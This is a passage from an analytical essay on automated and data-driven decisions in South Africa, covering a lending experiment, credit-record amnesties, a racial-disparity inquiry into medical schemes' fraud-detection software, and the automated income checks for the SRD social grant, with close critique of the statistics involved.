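About 123 of the 172 borrowers repaid in full, and the normal rules would have refused all of them. Among applicants with lower scores, those the officers had first rejected repaid slightly more often than those they had accepted. With only 85 loans in that group, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that officers could tell good risks from bad among low scorers. The officers did better with higher scorers, where those they had rejected repaid noticeably less often than those they had accepted.

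This is close to the remedy for selective labels described earlier. It worked only partly because the officers rejected 153 of the selected applicants a second time. The repayment rate for the whole selected group could range from 38 percent, if all 153 would have defaulted, to 85 percent, if all would have repaid. The true rate is presumably somewhere between, and probably below 71.5 percent if the officers' second look had any value. The experiment provides no evidence about the 705 people marked as clearly unfit.

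Karlan and Zinman's study does not measure racial bias. About 95 percent of the surveyed applicants were black in the broad sense, so the harm from refusing good payers fell almost entirely on black people. But the study does not report the race of the 1,405 people approved in the normal way, a group that may have had just as high a share of black people.

The survey's figures on debt are poor because half of the people known to have borrowed from the lender reported no borrowing at all. There is less reason to doubt its answers about jobs or hunger. An average can also hide harm to some borrowers. Around 49 of the 172 borrowers had not repaid in full by May 2005, and the lender pursued defaulters with collection calls, court summonses and deductions from wages. A loan that helped most people keep their jobs may well have left some of those 49 worse off.

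The lender merged into a large bank group in 2005, before it could act on the results, and no South African lender appears to have published a similar test since. The findings come from eight branches and one expensive type of loan, so the 71.5 percent repayment rate may not hold for applicants a bank rejects today. A bank could run its own test at modest cost, since the 172 loans in this one brought in about R35,000 more than they cost, including staff time.

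### Two credit amnesties

The South African government has twice ordered credit bureaux to delete bad records, which changed the data that scoring models learn from without changing anybody's debts. The 2007 amnesty was narrow, requiring bureaux to remove court judgments of up to R50,000 that the consumer had paid by the end of that year, along with adverse entries for debts under R500. In *Removal of adverse credit information and information on paid-up judgments*, the trade minister, Davies (2014), said that consumers had to take steps to claim the amnesty, and that most could not take advantage of it because they hadn't heard of it or found the process too complicated.

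The second amnesty took effect on 1 April 2014 and was automatic. For debts of any size, the bureaux deleted labels such as "default" and "slow paying", notes of enforcement action such as "written off", and judgments where the consumer had paid the capital sum. The government hoped that people whose finances had recovered would be able to borrow, rent homes and find work, since some employers were rejecting applicants with bad credit records. According to figures from the bureaux's association, cited by Kelly-Louw, about 5 million people had benefited by September 2014, and the bureaux had removed 13 million adverse labels and 100,000 judgments. The government had predicted that 1.6 million people would benefit.

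The deletion removed less information than these numbers suggest. Payment profiles stayed, and Kelly-Louw argues that they could still show missed instalments and months of delay, because these are facts and the regulations targeted subjective labels. A lender could infer a default from seeing the months of delay rise from zero to five, much as it could infer race from an address after race had been deleted from a data set. Similarly, according to an analysis that IOL published in 2014, the effect on lenders' risk would depend on how well they could infer past trouble from payment histories.

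The regulations barred lenders from using deleted information for any purpose, including credit scoring, but did not make clear whether this covered a lender's own files on existing customers. Mondaq reports that the rating agency Fitch expected little effect on large banks because they would keep their borrowers' histories. If they did, the amnesty helped people most at lenders that had never dealt with them. It may also have given large banks an advantage over new competitors, which had only the cleaned record.

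The effect on defaults is disputed. Mail & Guardian's *Two million South Africans still fail to stay out of debt* (2015) used data from the bureau Compuscan. Before the deletion, 3 million people had an account under enforcement action as the worst entry on their record. The count fell to zero in April 2014 and reached 2.01 million by December. The newspaper concluded that two million people had their records cleared and damaged them again within months. But the published totals don't follow individuals, so some of the 2.01 million may never have had an adverse entry before. Others were presumably still behind on the same old debts, since the amnesty cancelled none of them and lenders went back to reporting defaults after 1 April. Complaints and enquiries to the Credit Ombud, which handles credit disputes, rose by half in 2014, partly because of these new listings.

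The evidence on the 2007 amnesty is also unclear. In a sample of its beneficiaries, 64 percent later took more credit. The Mail & Guardian reports that 74 percent of those borrowers ended up with bad accounts, while Mondaq reports that 48 percent of them had a default or judgment within five years. Both figures may come from the same finding, because 74 percent of the 64 percent who borrowed is about 47 percent of the whole sample. The 48 percent may therefore be a share of the whole sample that was misreported as a share of the borrowers.

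Neither figure comes with a comparison group, so although both look bad, they don't show what effect the amnesty had. Davies pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis fell in the middle of the period. Over roughly the same years, the share of all credit-active consumers with impaired records rose from 37.7 to 46.9 percent, according to figures in JustMoney. Measuring the amnesty's effect would require comparing beneficiaries with similar people whose debts were just too large to qualify, and nobody seems to have done so.

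Foreign research gives a better idea of how lenders respond. In 2012 Chile stopped its credit bureaux from reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, 21 percent of its adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) used machine learning to estimate how the deletion changed the default risk lenders would predict for each borrower. People whose predicted risk went up borrowed less afterwards.

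Deleting bad credit records can raise the predicted risk of people who never had one, because lenders can no longer tell them from people who did. Suppose 100 people with clean records default at a rate of 10 percent and 20 people with bad records at 40 percent. Once the bad records are deleted, a lender sees 120 similar people, of whom 18 will default, so each looks like a 15 percent risk, which helps the 20 and hurts the 100. In Sweden, banks tightened their lending standards when credit bureaux began to delete negative entries after three years instead of an average of three and a half, according to *Should defaults be forgotten?*.

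A model that loses an informative column will put more weight on whatever is correlated with it, and given South Africa's history, address is an obvious candidate. An amnesty meant to help poor borrowers could therefore lower the scores of township residents who had always paid on time. No South African study has tested this, and the surviving payment profiles probably limited any damage. The risk still matters because a 2014 amendment to the National Credit Act made part of the amnesty permanent. Lenders must now tell the bureaux within seven days when a consumer settles a debt, and the bureaux have another seven days to remove the adverse entry.

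### Scoring on alternative data

To score people with little credit history, lenders use alternative data, which are records from outside the credit system such as mobile phone use, retail purchases, rent payments or bank transactions. The FSCA argues that such data have real potential to bring excluded South Africans into formal finance, but also warns that incomplete and fragmented data can produce systematic bias in credit decisions and reinforce exclusion. Its document gives no measurements for either claim.

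Published research doesn't fill this gap. The 2026 study of thin-file borrowers mentioned earlier predicted who has a bank account, not who repays loans. Kenya's Fuliza shows that a phone company can lend on a huge scale using automated profiles, but the volume of loans doesn't show whether banks would have refused these borrowers or whether the loans helped them.

The answer probably varies with the kind of record. Someone who has paid rent on time for five years has shown the habit a lender cares about, and the record distinguishes that person from a less reliable neighbour in the same street. The supermarket branch where they both shop gives the lender little information beyond their address. The language setting on a phone may be a better indicator of ethnic group than of finances. Bank transactions show steady wages and regular savings, but also where someone buys groceries and which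 relatives they send money to.

Before using a new data source, a lender could test whether it improves the ranking of borrowers who live in the same area, and how well it predicts race on its own. Rent records would probably improve the ranking and reveal little about race. A source that predicts race well but adds almost nothing to the ranking within an area is acting as a proxy for race, and the lender would lose little accuracy by dropping it.

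Such a check still relies on people who got loans. A model trained on phone records learns from borrowers whom the old rules accepted, so its predictions are less reliable for people unlike them. If a phone-based model approves more township applicants, the additional borrowers may be good payers whom the bureau score wrongly excluded, or they may default. A lender can use Karlan and Zinman's method to find out, by approving a random share of the applicants whom only one of the two would approve. Small loans would limit the losses, and each would add a repayment record for a borrower with little credit history.

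## What a seven-year record of medical fraud findings shows

No South African lender appears to have let outsiders check its decisions by race. But three health funders gave a public inquiry their records of every practitioner they had found guilty of fraud, waste or abuse from 2012 to June 2019. The records show a clear racial gap but provide much less evidence about whether software caused it.

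A medical scheme is a South African health insurance fund that pays doctors, physiotherapists, pharmacies and other practitioners for treating its members. Under section 59(3) of the Medical Schemes Act, a scheme that has paid a claim in error, or lost money through theft, fraud, negligence or misconduct, can deduct the amount from later payments, which is known as a clawback. The industry calls the conduct that clawbacks target "fraud, waste and abuse". The Act does not define this phrase, which can cover anything from organised theft to an honest mistake with a billing code.

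In early 2019, black practitioners from two associations, Solutionist Thinkers and the NHCPA, accused schemes of singling them out for audits, withholding their money and forcing them to sign acknowledgements of debt. The regulator, the Council for Medical Schemes, appointed three advocates to investigate. Ngcukaitobi, Hassim and Williams (2025), in *Inquiry into Allegations of Unfair Racial Discrimination and Procedural Unfairness*, concluded that the schemes had found black practitioners guilty considerably more often than others. One scheme tried and failed to get a court to block the advocates' interim report, which came out in January 2021. The work then stalled for two years. The final report is dated 25 April 2025 and became public that July.

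The records came from Discovery Health, which administers the Discovery Health Medical Scheme; GEMS, the Government Employees Medical Scheme; and Medscheme, which administers several schemes, including the one for the police. The panel called all three "schemes" for short.

### From a flag to a finding of guilt

Each scheme used software to pick out suspicious practitioners. Discovery built its own, called the Risk Rating Tool. GEMS outsourced the task to Metropolitan, which used a tool bought from IBM. Medscheme licensed a model from Fair Isaac, the American company behind the FICO credit score. Tip-offs from members and whistleblowers could also start an investigation.

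After a flag, staff asked the practitioner for more information and then decided whether fraud, waste or abuse had taken place. Section 71 was not yet in force, and it probably would not have applied anyway because staff made the final decision.

The records list the practitioners whom each scheme found guilty, not those its software flagged, so on their own they cannot show whether a racial gap in the findings arose in the software or in the investigations. Suppose the software flags 10 percent of black practitioners and 5 percent of others, and investigators find 40 percent of each flagged group guilty. The schemes then find 4 percent of black practitioners and 2 percent of others guilty, and the gap comes from the software. The records would be the same if the software flagged 8 percent of both groups, but investigators found half of the flagged black practitioners guilty and only a quarter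 of the other flagged practitioners.

We need a count of flags by race to tell these cases apart. Discovery complained that the panel's statistician, Zaid Kimmie, had ignored the rate at which its tool flagged practitioners. Ngcukaitobi and colleagues replied that they had never asked him to measure it. That measurement would have been useful, because investigators at Discovery could see practitioners' surnames, so they might have been biased even if the software was not.

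### Inferring race from surnames

The records included names and practice numbers but not race, so Kimmie inferred race from surnames. Researchers abroad had used this method, but nobody had applied it to South African data of this kind. He classified practitioners as "non-black" unless their surnames clearly suggested that they were black.

This default usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a scheme finds 60 of 1,000 black practitioners guilty, and 60 of 2,000 others. The rates are 6 and 3 percent, a risk ratio of 2. If 200 of the black practitioners have ambiguous surnames and are counted in the other group, about 12 guilty findings move with them. The other group's rate rises to 3.3 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

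The example assumes that practitioners with ambiguous surnames are found guilty as often as other black practitioners, which may not be true. Many Coloured South Africans have Afrikaans or English surnames, so the non-black group probably includes a good number of them. If schemes found Coloured practitioners guilty less often than black African and Indian ones, the method would overstate the ratio for black practitioners under the panel's broad definition.

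Discovery disputed Kimmie's classification even though it had used names to classify its own practitioners by race. The accounting firm Deloitte checked Discovery's work in January 2020 and described surname analysis as inexpensive and efficient. The panel was wrong to treat this as an endorsement of Kimmie, because Deloitte was reviewing Discovery's classification and warned that its actual accuracy was impossible to measure. Deloitte also described a method that uses home addresses, which would have worked less well here because most practitioners are middle class and an address in a mixed suburb is weak evidence of race.

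GEMS's experts said they had also found classification errors, but GEMS never gave the panel the results. Asking a few hundred randomly chosen practitioners how they classify themselves would have shown how often their surnames led to the wrong classification.

### How large the gap is

Kimmie's first analysis, in 2019, found that the schemes together were almost one and a half times as likely to find a black practitioner guilty as a non-black one. The schemes raised two objections that he accepted and acted on. The first was that he had ignored exposure, meaning how much business each practitioner did with a scheme. GEMS's actuaries gave the hypothetical example of five black practitioners with 95 consultations each and five others with five each. The black practitioners are half the group but handle 95 percent of the consultations, so a scheme that checks claims will investigate them more.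 The second objection was that hospitals and companies have no race, but the analysis had counted them all as non-black by default.

In November 2023 Kimmie repeated the analysis on two lists. One contained every practice, and the other left out just under 6,500 whose names included words such as "hospital", "clinic" or "incorporated". For each list he calculated the ratio first without adjusting for the number of visits or claims, then with that number included, and then with practitioners sorted into ten equal bands by it. The bands keep a few practices with very large numbers of visits from distorting the result.

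| Risk ratio, 2012 to June 2019 | GEMS | Discovery | Medscheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All practices, no adjustment | 1.76 | 1.37 | 3.21 |
| All practices, number of visits | 2.18 | 1.73 | 3.21 |
| All practices, bands of visits | 1.50 | 2.23 | 3.37 |
| Without corporate practices, no adjustment | 1.99 | 1.48 | 3.41 |
| Without corporate practices, number of visits | 2.39 | 1.80 | 3.41 |
| Without corporate practices, bands of visits | 1.57 | 2.34 | 3.38 |

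The ratio therefore ranges from 1.5 to 2.39 for GEMS, 1.37 to 2.34 for Discovery, and 3.21 to 3.41 for Medscheme. The margin of error around each of these 18 figures stays above 1.

Leaving out corporate practices raised the unadjusted ratio at every scheme, presumably because the schemes had found those practices guilty more often than individual non-black practitioners. GEMS's experts said Kimmie had missed nearly 8,000 other state, group and corporate practices, though GEMS did not supply a list. If these practices resemble the ones he removed, removing them too would widen the gap.

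The objection about exposure was partly right for GEMS. Sorting practitioners into bands lowered its ratio from 1.76 to 1.50, which suggests that black practitioners saw more of its members. At Discovery, the same adjustment raised the ratio from 1.37 to 2.23. Black practitioners apparently saw fewer of Discovery's members, so exposure makes the gap there harder to explain. GEMS and Medscheme accepted how Kimmie adjusted for visits, but Discovery argued that he should have given more weight to practitioners with more visits.

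Discovery has better grounds to question the figure of 2.34. It is higher than the ratio for any single year calculated in the same way, which ranged from 1.48 in 2019 to 2.12 in 2017. Combining the years probably inflated it, so the yearly figures are more reliable, and they still show a gap in every year.

Medscheme's ratios were the highest throughout, but before 2016 it found only about 70 practitioners guilty a year, or roughly 0.2 percent. Its highest yearly ratio, about 8 in 2015, is therefore based on few cases. From 2016, when it found more practitioners guilty, the ratio was between 2.7 and 4.2 on the full list, before any adjustment for visits.

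### Differences between disciplines

Black practitioners might work more often in the disciplines that schemes investigate most. Kimmie provides separate tables for 26 disciplines, so we can check this by comparing practitioners who do the same work. The ranges below cover the same six calculations as before.

| Risk ratio, 2012 to June 2019 | GEMS | Discovery | Medscheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapists | 3.02 to 4.79 | 1.64 to 4.20 | 8.15 to 9.38 |
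| General practitioners | 1.62 to 2.41 | 1.43 to 2.26 | 2.26 to 3.02 |

The gap persists within both disciplines, so the choice of discipline cannot fully explain it. There was no clear gap among Discovery's paediatricians, whose ratio was between 0.98 and 1.11, with margins of error that all include 1.

Discovery argued that such variation points to factors other than race. It may, but biased software could also produce it, because a tool may work quite differently for physiotherapists, who see the same patient many times, than for paediatricians. Comparing what the tool measured in the two disciplines would be a useful next step.

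The results for small groups should be read with caution. The panel's examples of extremely high ratios included GEMS's black dental therapists in 2014, at about 3, and Medscheme's black anaesthetists in 2018, at about 6.5. Kimmie's tables also give a 95 percent confidence interval for each ratio, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. With corporate practices excluded and no adjustment for visits, the interval runs from 0.57 to 21 for the dental therapists and from 0.61 to 118 for the anaesthetists. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no gap. Over the whole period, GEMS found black dental therapists guilty somewhat less often than others, though that difference could also be due to chance. The panel's third example, Discovery's black psychiatrists in 2017, is better supported, with a ratio of 3.44 and an interval from 1.61 to 7.35.

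Kimmie's tables are a better source than the panel's text, which also contains errors. The text describes a ratio of 4 as "400% more likely", when four times as likely is 300 percent more, and it gives two different ratios for Discovery's obstetricians in the same paragraph.

A more serious mistake concerns p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the one measured if race and guilty findings were unrelated. The p-value for the first overall ratio was practically zero, which all but rules out chance. But Ngcukaitobi and colleagues wrote that with a p-value below 0.01, the ratio could likely "be attributed to the provider being black". A p-value cannot show that, because it would be just as small if schemes found black practitioners guilty more often only because of how those practitioners received payment. Kimmie had written that his results were a correlation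 and that another variable might explain it.

### The "neutral software" defence

All three schemes denied causing the gap. GEMS called its analytical process "neutral and independent". Discovery's lawyers said its whole system was built "in a race neutral way". Medscheme argued that it could not be responsible for its ratio until someone identified something it had done to cause that ratio.

Software that leaves out race can still be biased, because billing records can contain proxies for race. For example, a tool that looks for practitioners whose claims differ from their colleagues' may flag a township physiotherapist who does more in each session than suburban colleagues because patients cannot afford to come back. This is only a possible mechanism. The panel interviewed the people who ran the systems, but its final report does not trace the gap to any particular input.

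Medscheme's argument about causes is stronger, because fixing a system requires knowing which step goes wrong, and the inquiry did not find that out. But Medscheme was far better placed than the panel to do so, because it held the flags, the case files and the software licence. The panel answered that the schemes had to explain the pattern in their own findings.

GEMS and Medscheme also blamed tip-offs, which they said they could not control. GEMS added that it had a legal duty to investigate them. The panel replied that this duty did not explain why investigations so often ended in guilty findings against black practitioners. But tip-offs could still explain the gap. If informants report black practitioners twice as often as others, and investigators confirm the same share of tip-offs about each group, the gap in guilty findings comes entirely from the informants.

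The schemes' own calculations are a better answer, because they show a gap whether or not a case began with a tip-off. When Medscheme left out cases that began with a whistleblower, its ratio was still 2.99. GEMS's actuaries calculated a ratio of 1.3 for cases from its tip-off line and 1.24 for cases from its software. The two figures are close, and both are above 1, the ratio that would mean no gap, although GEMS cited the lower one as evidence that its software was neutral.

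### The schemes' own ratios

The schemes' experts produced much lower overall ratios than Kimmie by adjusting for other variables. GEMS's actuaries calculated 1.28, though they considered the underlying analysis too flawed to give a correct figure. Discovery calculated 1.09. Medscheme's expert, Mike Bergh, calculated several ratios between 0.88 and 1.35, depending on which variables he included. These were a practitioner's discipline, number of claims, legal form and network membership, and whether the case began with a tip-off.

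The three schemes chose different variables, and the panel complained that none had explained how it chose them. An analyst with enough variables to pick from can often make a gap shrink or disappear, whether or not the result means anything, so each adjustment needs a good reason. The longest argument was about direct payment.

### The dispute over direct payment

A scheme can pay a practitioner directly or pay the patient, who then settles the bill. Discovery argued that direct payment gives practitioners more opportunity for fraud, presumably because the patient has less reason to check the bill. It said the payment method accounted for most of the fall in its ratio to 1.09. Discovery's outside experts compared black and other practitioners within each payment group and calculated ratios of 1.04 and 0.98, which would mean practically no gap.

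Discovery's 2019 data contain the numbers needed to check this. Direct payment was more common among black practitioners, of whom 81 percent received it (10,423 of 12,833), compared with 65 percent of others (17,297 of 26,611). Discovery stressed that most practitioners on direct payment were white, but this does not affect the comparison, because most practitioners overall were not black.

These two percentages limit how much of the gap between black practitioners and others direct payment can explain. If the risk of a guilty finding depended only on the payment method, the gap would be widest when the scheme never found anyone on indirect payment guilty. In that case, 81 percent of black practitioners and 65 percent of others would face the same risk and everyone else would face none, so the risk ratio would be 0.81/0.65, or about 1.25. The ratio would be lower if practitioners on indirect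 payment were also sometimes found guilty. For instance, it would be 1.16 if direct payment made a guilty finding four times as likely. The inquiry did not calculate this limit, which follows from Kimmie's percentages.

Discovery's unadjusted ratio for the whole period was 1.37, or 1.48 without corporate practices. Direct payment alone cannot explain either figure. On the full list, it could in principle explain the whole gap in the five of the eight years when the ratio was 1.23 or less, but not in 2015, 2016 or 2017. Kimmie noted that Discovery's experts had excluded 2017, the year with the widest gap, as an outlier, which he called unjustifiable. The exclusion probably helps explain why they found so little difference.

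The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no factor that raises the risk of a guilty finding. To explain Medscheme's ratio of 3.2 by itself, a factor would have to be at least 3.2 times as common among black practitioners as among others. Many small factors could together produce the same ratio.

### Confounder or mediator

Kimmie refused to adjust for direct payment because he did not consider it a confounder. A confounder cannot be a consequence of race, and he reasoned that black practitioners are more often on direct payment because they more often treat patients who cannot afford to pay upfront. Payment method would then be a mediator, like income in the earlier lending example.

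The panel misstated this argument. Kimmie's reason for saying that direct payment was not a confounder was where its link to race came from. The panel wrote that direct payment could not be a confounder because black practitioners were more likely to be on it. Every confounder is linked to race, so the link alone does not rule out direct payment as a confounder. Discovery was also mistaken when it replied that direct payment was a confounder because most practitioners in both groups were on it.

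As with income, the adjusted and unadjusted ratios measure different things, so an unadjusted ratio of 1.4 would still matter even if the ratio were near 1 after adjusting for payment method. An adjusted ratio near 1 would mean that the system burdens black practitioners largely through payment method, and the scheme would still have to justify that. Discovery's lawyers called the disproportion "coincidental" because it arose from outside factors such as direct payment, but the link between race and payment method is not a coincidence if apartheid left black practitioners with poorer patients.

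Two points weaken Kimmie's position. First, he adjusted for the number of visits, which may also depend partly on race, since black practitioners may see more patients from some schemes and fewer from others. The usual reason for adjusting for visits is that they measure the opportunity to submit false claims, and Discovery said much the same about direct payment. Second, he could have published the ratio with and without the adjustment for payment method, as he did for visits, to show how much difference it made.

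Discovery's comparison within payment groups has its own problem, because schemes sometimes move practitioners they suspect onto indirect payment. If Discovery recorded the payment method after an investigation had begun, the method could be a result of the investigation, and the comparison could make the gap look smaller or larger than it was.

Bergh made perhaps the most useful contribution. He accepted that direct payment, tip-offs and work as an "auxiliary" provider, a category Medscheme defines, were not confounders. He argued that they still mattered because they were part of the mechanism, and knowing the mechanism suggests what to change. Medscheme could, for example, ignore its software's scores for auxiliary providers. Bergh used this argument to defend Medscheme, saying such factors were outside its control. But the argument also counts against Medscheme, because a scheme decides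 how much weight its software gives to a score and how it handles a tip-off, so it can change both.

GEMS and one of Discovery's experts suggested wider social causes for the racial gap. GEMS's actuaries wrote that "societal ills" such as economic hardship might be related to fraud. The panel answered that when hardship results from race, it is illogical to use it to explain away a racial gap. This reasoning shows that such hardship is not a confounder, but it doesn't show whether hardship leads some practitioners to submit more false claims.

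### What the panel found and what it assumed

A risk ratio above 1 can mean that one group commits more fraud, waste or abuse, or that schemes are more likely to catch or blame its members. Ngcukaitobi and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities, then assumed that black and other practitioners were equally inclined to misconduct. They offered no evidence for this assumption, though it is a reasonable starting point for a legal inquiry and a decent presumption about people. The fraud, waste and abuse category also includes coding mistakes and wasteful billing, which may depend on training and office support as much as on honesty.

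The panel did not check whether the findings of guilt were correct. It said this did not matter, because guilty people also have a right not to suffer discrimination. Schemes can indeed discriminate without making mistakes. If 5 percent of each group overcharge and a scheme checks one group twice as often, it can double that group's rate of guilty findings even if every finding is correct. But accuracy matters for deciding what to change. If many findings against black practitioners were wrong, the schemes took money from innocent people. If nearly all were right, either others got away with the same conduct or the groups really differed.

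An independent audit of a random sample of case files could have distinguished between these possibilities. Without seeing names, the auditors would review findings against both groups and the files of some practitioners whom the software never flagged. If they overturned more findings against black practitioners, the investigators would be at fault. The software would be at fault if overcharging was as common among unflagged practitioners in the other group as among flagged black practitioners.

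The panel also retreated from its 2021 interim legal finding that the schemes' systems discriminated unfairly. In the final report, it made what it called only a factual finding, that the risk ratios show racial discrimination, and did not decide whether that discrimination was unfair under the Constitution or the Equality Act. It explained that years had passed, the schemes had changed their systems, and a legal finding might lead to prolonged litigation. It preferred to leave individual claims to be decided on their own facts. It also stressed that its finding did not mean the schemes were racist.

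The panel used the balance of probabilities as its standard of proof and weighed the ratios together with testimony from practitioners who believed they had suffered discrimination. The testimony shows how those practitioners experienced the system but not how the schemes treated other people, so the case for a racial gap rests mainly on the ratios. These are strong evidence that the schemes found black practitioners guilty more often, but only weak evidence of why they did so.

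### Recommendations and reforms

The regulator does not have to accept the panel's findings or recommendations. The panel asked for schemes to warn practitioners as soon as they notice a billing problem, and for a review of how far back schemes can audit and recover money, often three years. It also asked for practitioners to have help when they negotiate a repayment. The interim report had been more specific, with a three-month limit for warnings and audits covering no more than a year to 18 months. The schemes had objected that some patterns of fraud become visible only over several years.

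The panel recommended complete transparency about the algorithms and AI that schemes use to monitor claims. Discovery had warned that publishing its algorithm would help people evade it, so the panel proposed a fallback that would give at least the regulator full access. This is a sensible compromise, because a regulator can inspect a tool without helping anyone evade it. But reading the code would not reveal a racial gap unless the regulator also knew whom the tool flagged.

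For that purpose, the panel wanted schemes and the regulator to calculate Kimmie's ratios every year for each discipline. Small numbers would make some of these ratios unreliable, and with 26 disciplines and the usual 5 percent threshold, each scheme could expect about one false alarm a year even if no gap existed. Combining several years of data for the smaller disciplines would help. The panel did not ask for a count of flags by race, which is the figure most likely to show where a gap begins.

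The schemes had already made changes by July 2023, when they last reported to the panel in detail. Medscheme had stopped using the Fair Isaac model and in April 2022 introduced its own system, DOTS, which uses machine learning to predict irregular claims. Medscheme said that DOTS used neutral information that did not identify race, and that staff could see a practitioner's details only after a flag. Neither measure removes proxies for race from billing patterns, and investigators still learn the practitioner's name. Medscheme told the panel almost nothing about the inputs, though it offered to explain more. The panel published no ratio for DOTS or for any other system after June 2019, so readers cannot tell from its report whether the gap has narrowed.

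GEMS extended its time limit for assessing a tip-off from 48 hours to ten working days and required senior managers to approve any move to indirect payment. It also renamed its forensic unit and stopped using the title "investigator" for the staff. Discovery set up a committee to separate fraud from honest coding errors, a forum with seven practitioners' associations, and an independent process for disputes. In June 2023 Solutionist Thinkers, one of the associations that had made the original complaints, told the panel that GEMS had improved but that Medscheme had got worse, and called Medscheme's auditors "brutal and ruthless". The association still believed that GEMS, Discovery and Medscheme all intentionally profiled black practitioners.

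The regulator had drafted rules for a tribunal to hear disputes about fraud investigations. It was also working on minimum standards for fraud-detection algorithms and a code on the use of patients' data in automated decisions. Schemes and practitioners had helped develop an industry code of good practice, which Medscheme signed in November 2022. The industry code bars schemes from putting practitioners on indirect payment for refusing to hand over confidential patient records.

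### The court rulings of June 2026

The interim report concluded that schemes exercise a public power when they recover money under section 59(3). They must therefore give practitioners notice and a fair chance to respond, and decide impartially and reasonably. This protection is valuable because, unlike the one in section 71, it applies whether or not software acted alone.

Moonstone's *High Court upholds medical schemes’ recovery powers* reports that a company owned by the South African Society of Physiotherapy went further and challenged the power itself in 2021, and that the High Court in Pretoria ruled against it on 17 June 2026. The court found that section 59(3) does not infringe the rights to just administrative action or access to courts, according to EBnet's *HFA welcomes High Court ruling affirming protection of member funds* (2026), which carries a statement by an association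 of medical schemes. The lawyers David and Ngubane add that, in the court's view, a practitioner who objects to a deduction still has a remedy.

The ruling leaves schemes with the power to recover money but does not settle whether they use it fairly, since a valid law can still be applied in a way that discriminates. Two days earlier, in a separate case, the High Court had confirmed that complaints against schemes must go through section 47 of the Act, which gives the scheme a right to be heard, rather than through the regulator's wider power of enquiry, as David and Ngubane report. A complaint about one practitioner's treatment is unlikely to expose a pattern like the one Kimmie found, because the practitioner does not have the scheme's records on other practitioners.

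The Equality Court could still decide whether the gap amounts to unfair discrimination. In 2023 the police scheme, Polmed, declined to comment on racial discrimination by schemes because a case was already before that court. A practitioner who sues there could use Kimmie's ratios to make the initial case the Equality Act requires.

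## What the court record on automated welfare checks shows

The medical schemes disclosed little about how their fraud software worked, but the rules of the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant are public because the government had to put them in regulations and has had to defend them in court since 2023. The court record shows in detail how automated checks turn away people who qualify, but it contains almost nothing about race.

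The grant began in May 2020 as Covid-19 relief. It now pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 whose means are below R624 a month. About 8 million people receive it, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The food poverty line, the official estimate of what a person needs for food alone, was R855 in mid-2026.

In July 2023, the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, sued the Department of Social Development and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which runs the grant. The National Treasury joined later to oppose the suit. The High Court judge, Twala (2025), ruled mostly in the two organisations' favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, and the government appealed.

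### How the system decides an application

People can apply only online. The form asks for the applicant's identity number, address, phone number, bank details and how much money they received in the last month, including gifts.

SASSA's computers then check government databases for signs of another income. The databases cover existing grants, the government payroll, unemployment insurance, student aid and income tax, and they are often out of date. *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, May's article for the investigative organisation Open Secrets, reports that tax information could be 18 months old and that employers didn't always update unemployment insurance records. Brenton van Vrede, who manages grants operations at SASSA, admitted to Open Secrets that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded".

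SASSA brought in the banks to compensate for these databases. It sends them a file of applicants, and each bank adds up all the money that entered an applicant's account in the previous month and reports whether the total was above R624. SASSA then makes the decision, using the bank's result if it conflicts with the database check. Contracts that Open Secrets obtained show that Absa, African Bank, FNB, Nedbank, Standard Bank and Tyme Bank do this work from March 2025 to July 2027. The banks repeat the check every month for as long as a person receives the grant.

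Some people must also pass an automated face recognition check. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) reports that this applied to anyone who changed their bank details or whose identity number SASSA's software had marked as a fraud risk, and that SASSA was about to extend it to every SRD applicant. The check requires a good photograph and a Smart ID card, the newer form of identity document.

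A rejected applicant has 90 days to appeal, again online. An independent tribunal appointed by the minister is supposed to decide the appeal, but the applicant may not submit evidence that was not in the original application. Howson and colleagues say that an appeal only repeats the original checks.

### When a deposit counts as income

Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant from March 2021 until January 2023. SASSA then told her that the bank check had found additional income. In her testimony, one of 79 accounts put before the High Court, she said the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. This was above the R624 threshold, so she lost the grant.

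Van Vrede said that when applicants complained, technicians checked whether the program had added up the deposits correctly. He thought errors were unlikely, and he is probably right about the addition. But checking the addition could not have helped Sibya, because the rule counted money she had to spend on a funeral.

The same money can also disqualify two people. Suppose a mother lends her daughter R650 from her savings, and the daughter repays it a month later. The daughter fails the check in the first month and the mother fails in the second, although neither has earned anything.

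Howson and colleagues asked people who had failed the bank check what the money was for. Of the 230 answers they list, 109 described occasional donations, many possibly from within the household, and 51 described money received on behalf of somebody else. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and used the respondent's account to collect payment. Only 31 answers, or 13 percent, described pay for work. People may understate their earnings in a survey, but if a bank reports only a total, that figure does not separate wages from other deposits, such as burial contributions.

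### The fall in recipients

The applicants' case relied on a fall in the number of people receiving the grant. In April 2022, new government regulations for the grant made applications online-only, lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350 and gave the bank check priority over the databases. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. Nobody in the case disputed these numbers.

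Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate was 69 percent in both months. The figures therefore don't show that the checks began to reject more people. Almost the entire drop in approvals came from people who had not applied under the new regulations, which covered only applications made from 1 April 2022. Some presumably didn't know they had to apply again, couldn't get online or thought the new threshold excluded them.

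After a legal challenge by Black Sash, a human rights organisation, the government raised the threshold to R624 in August 2022. By March 2023 about 14 million people were applying and 8.3 million were approved, a rate of 59 percent. Rejections had become more common despite the higher threshold. Stricter checks may explain this, but people with slightly higher incomes had also started applying again.

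allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports a larger fall, from 16 million beneficiaries at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Twala also wrote that more than 16 million people had benefited. But SERI's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister for Social Development*, the case page of the applicants' lawyers, gives close to 16 million as the peak number of *applications*. The 16 million may include everyone who applied for the grant, or everyone who was paid it at any time. Either count is a poor baseline for comparison with one month's approvals.

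### How many eligible people the checks reject

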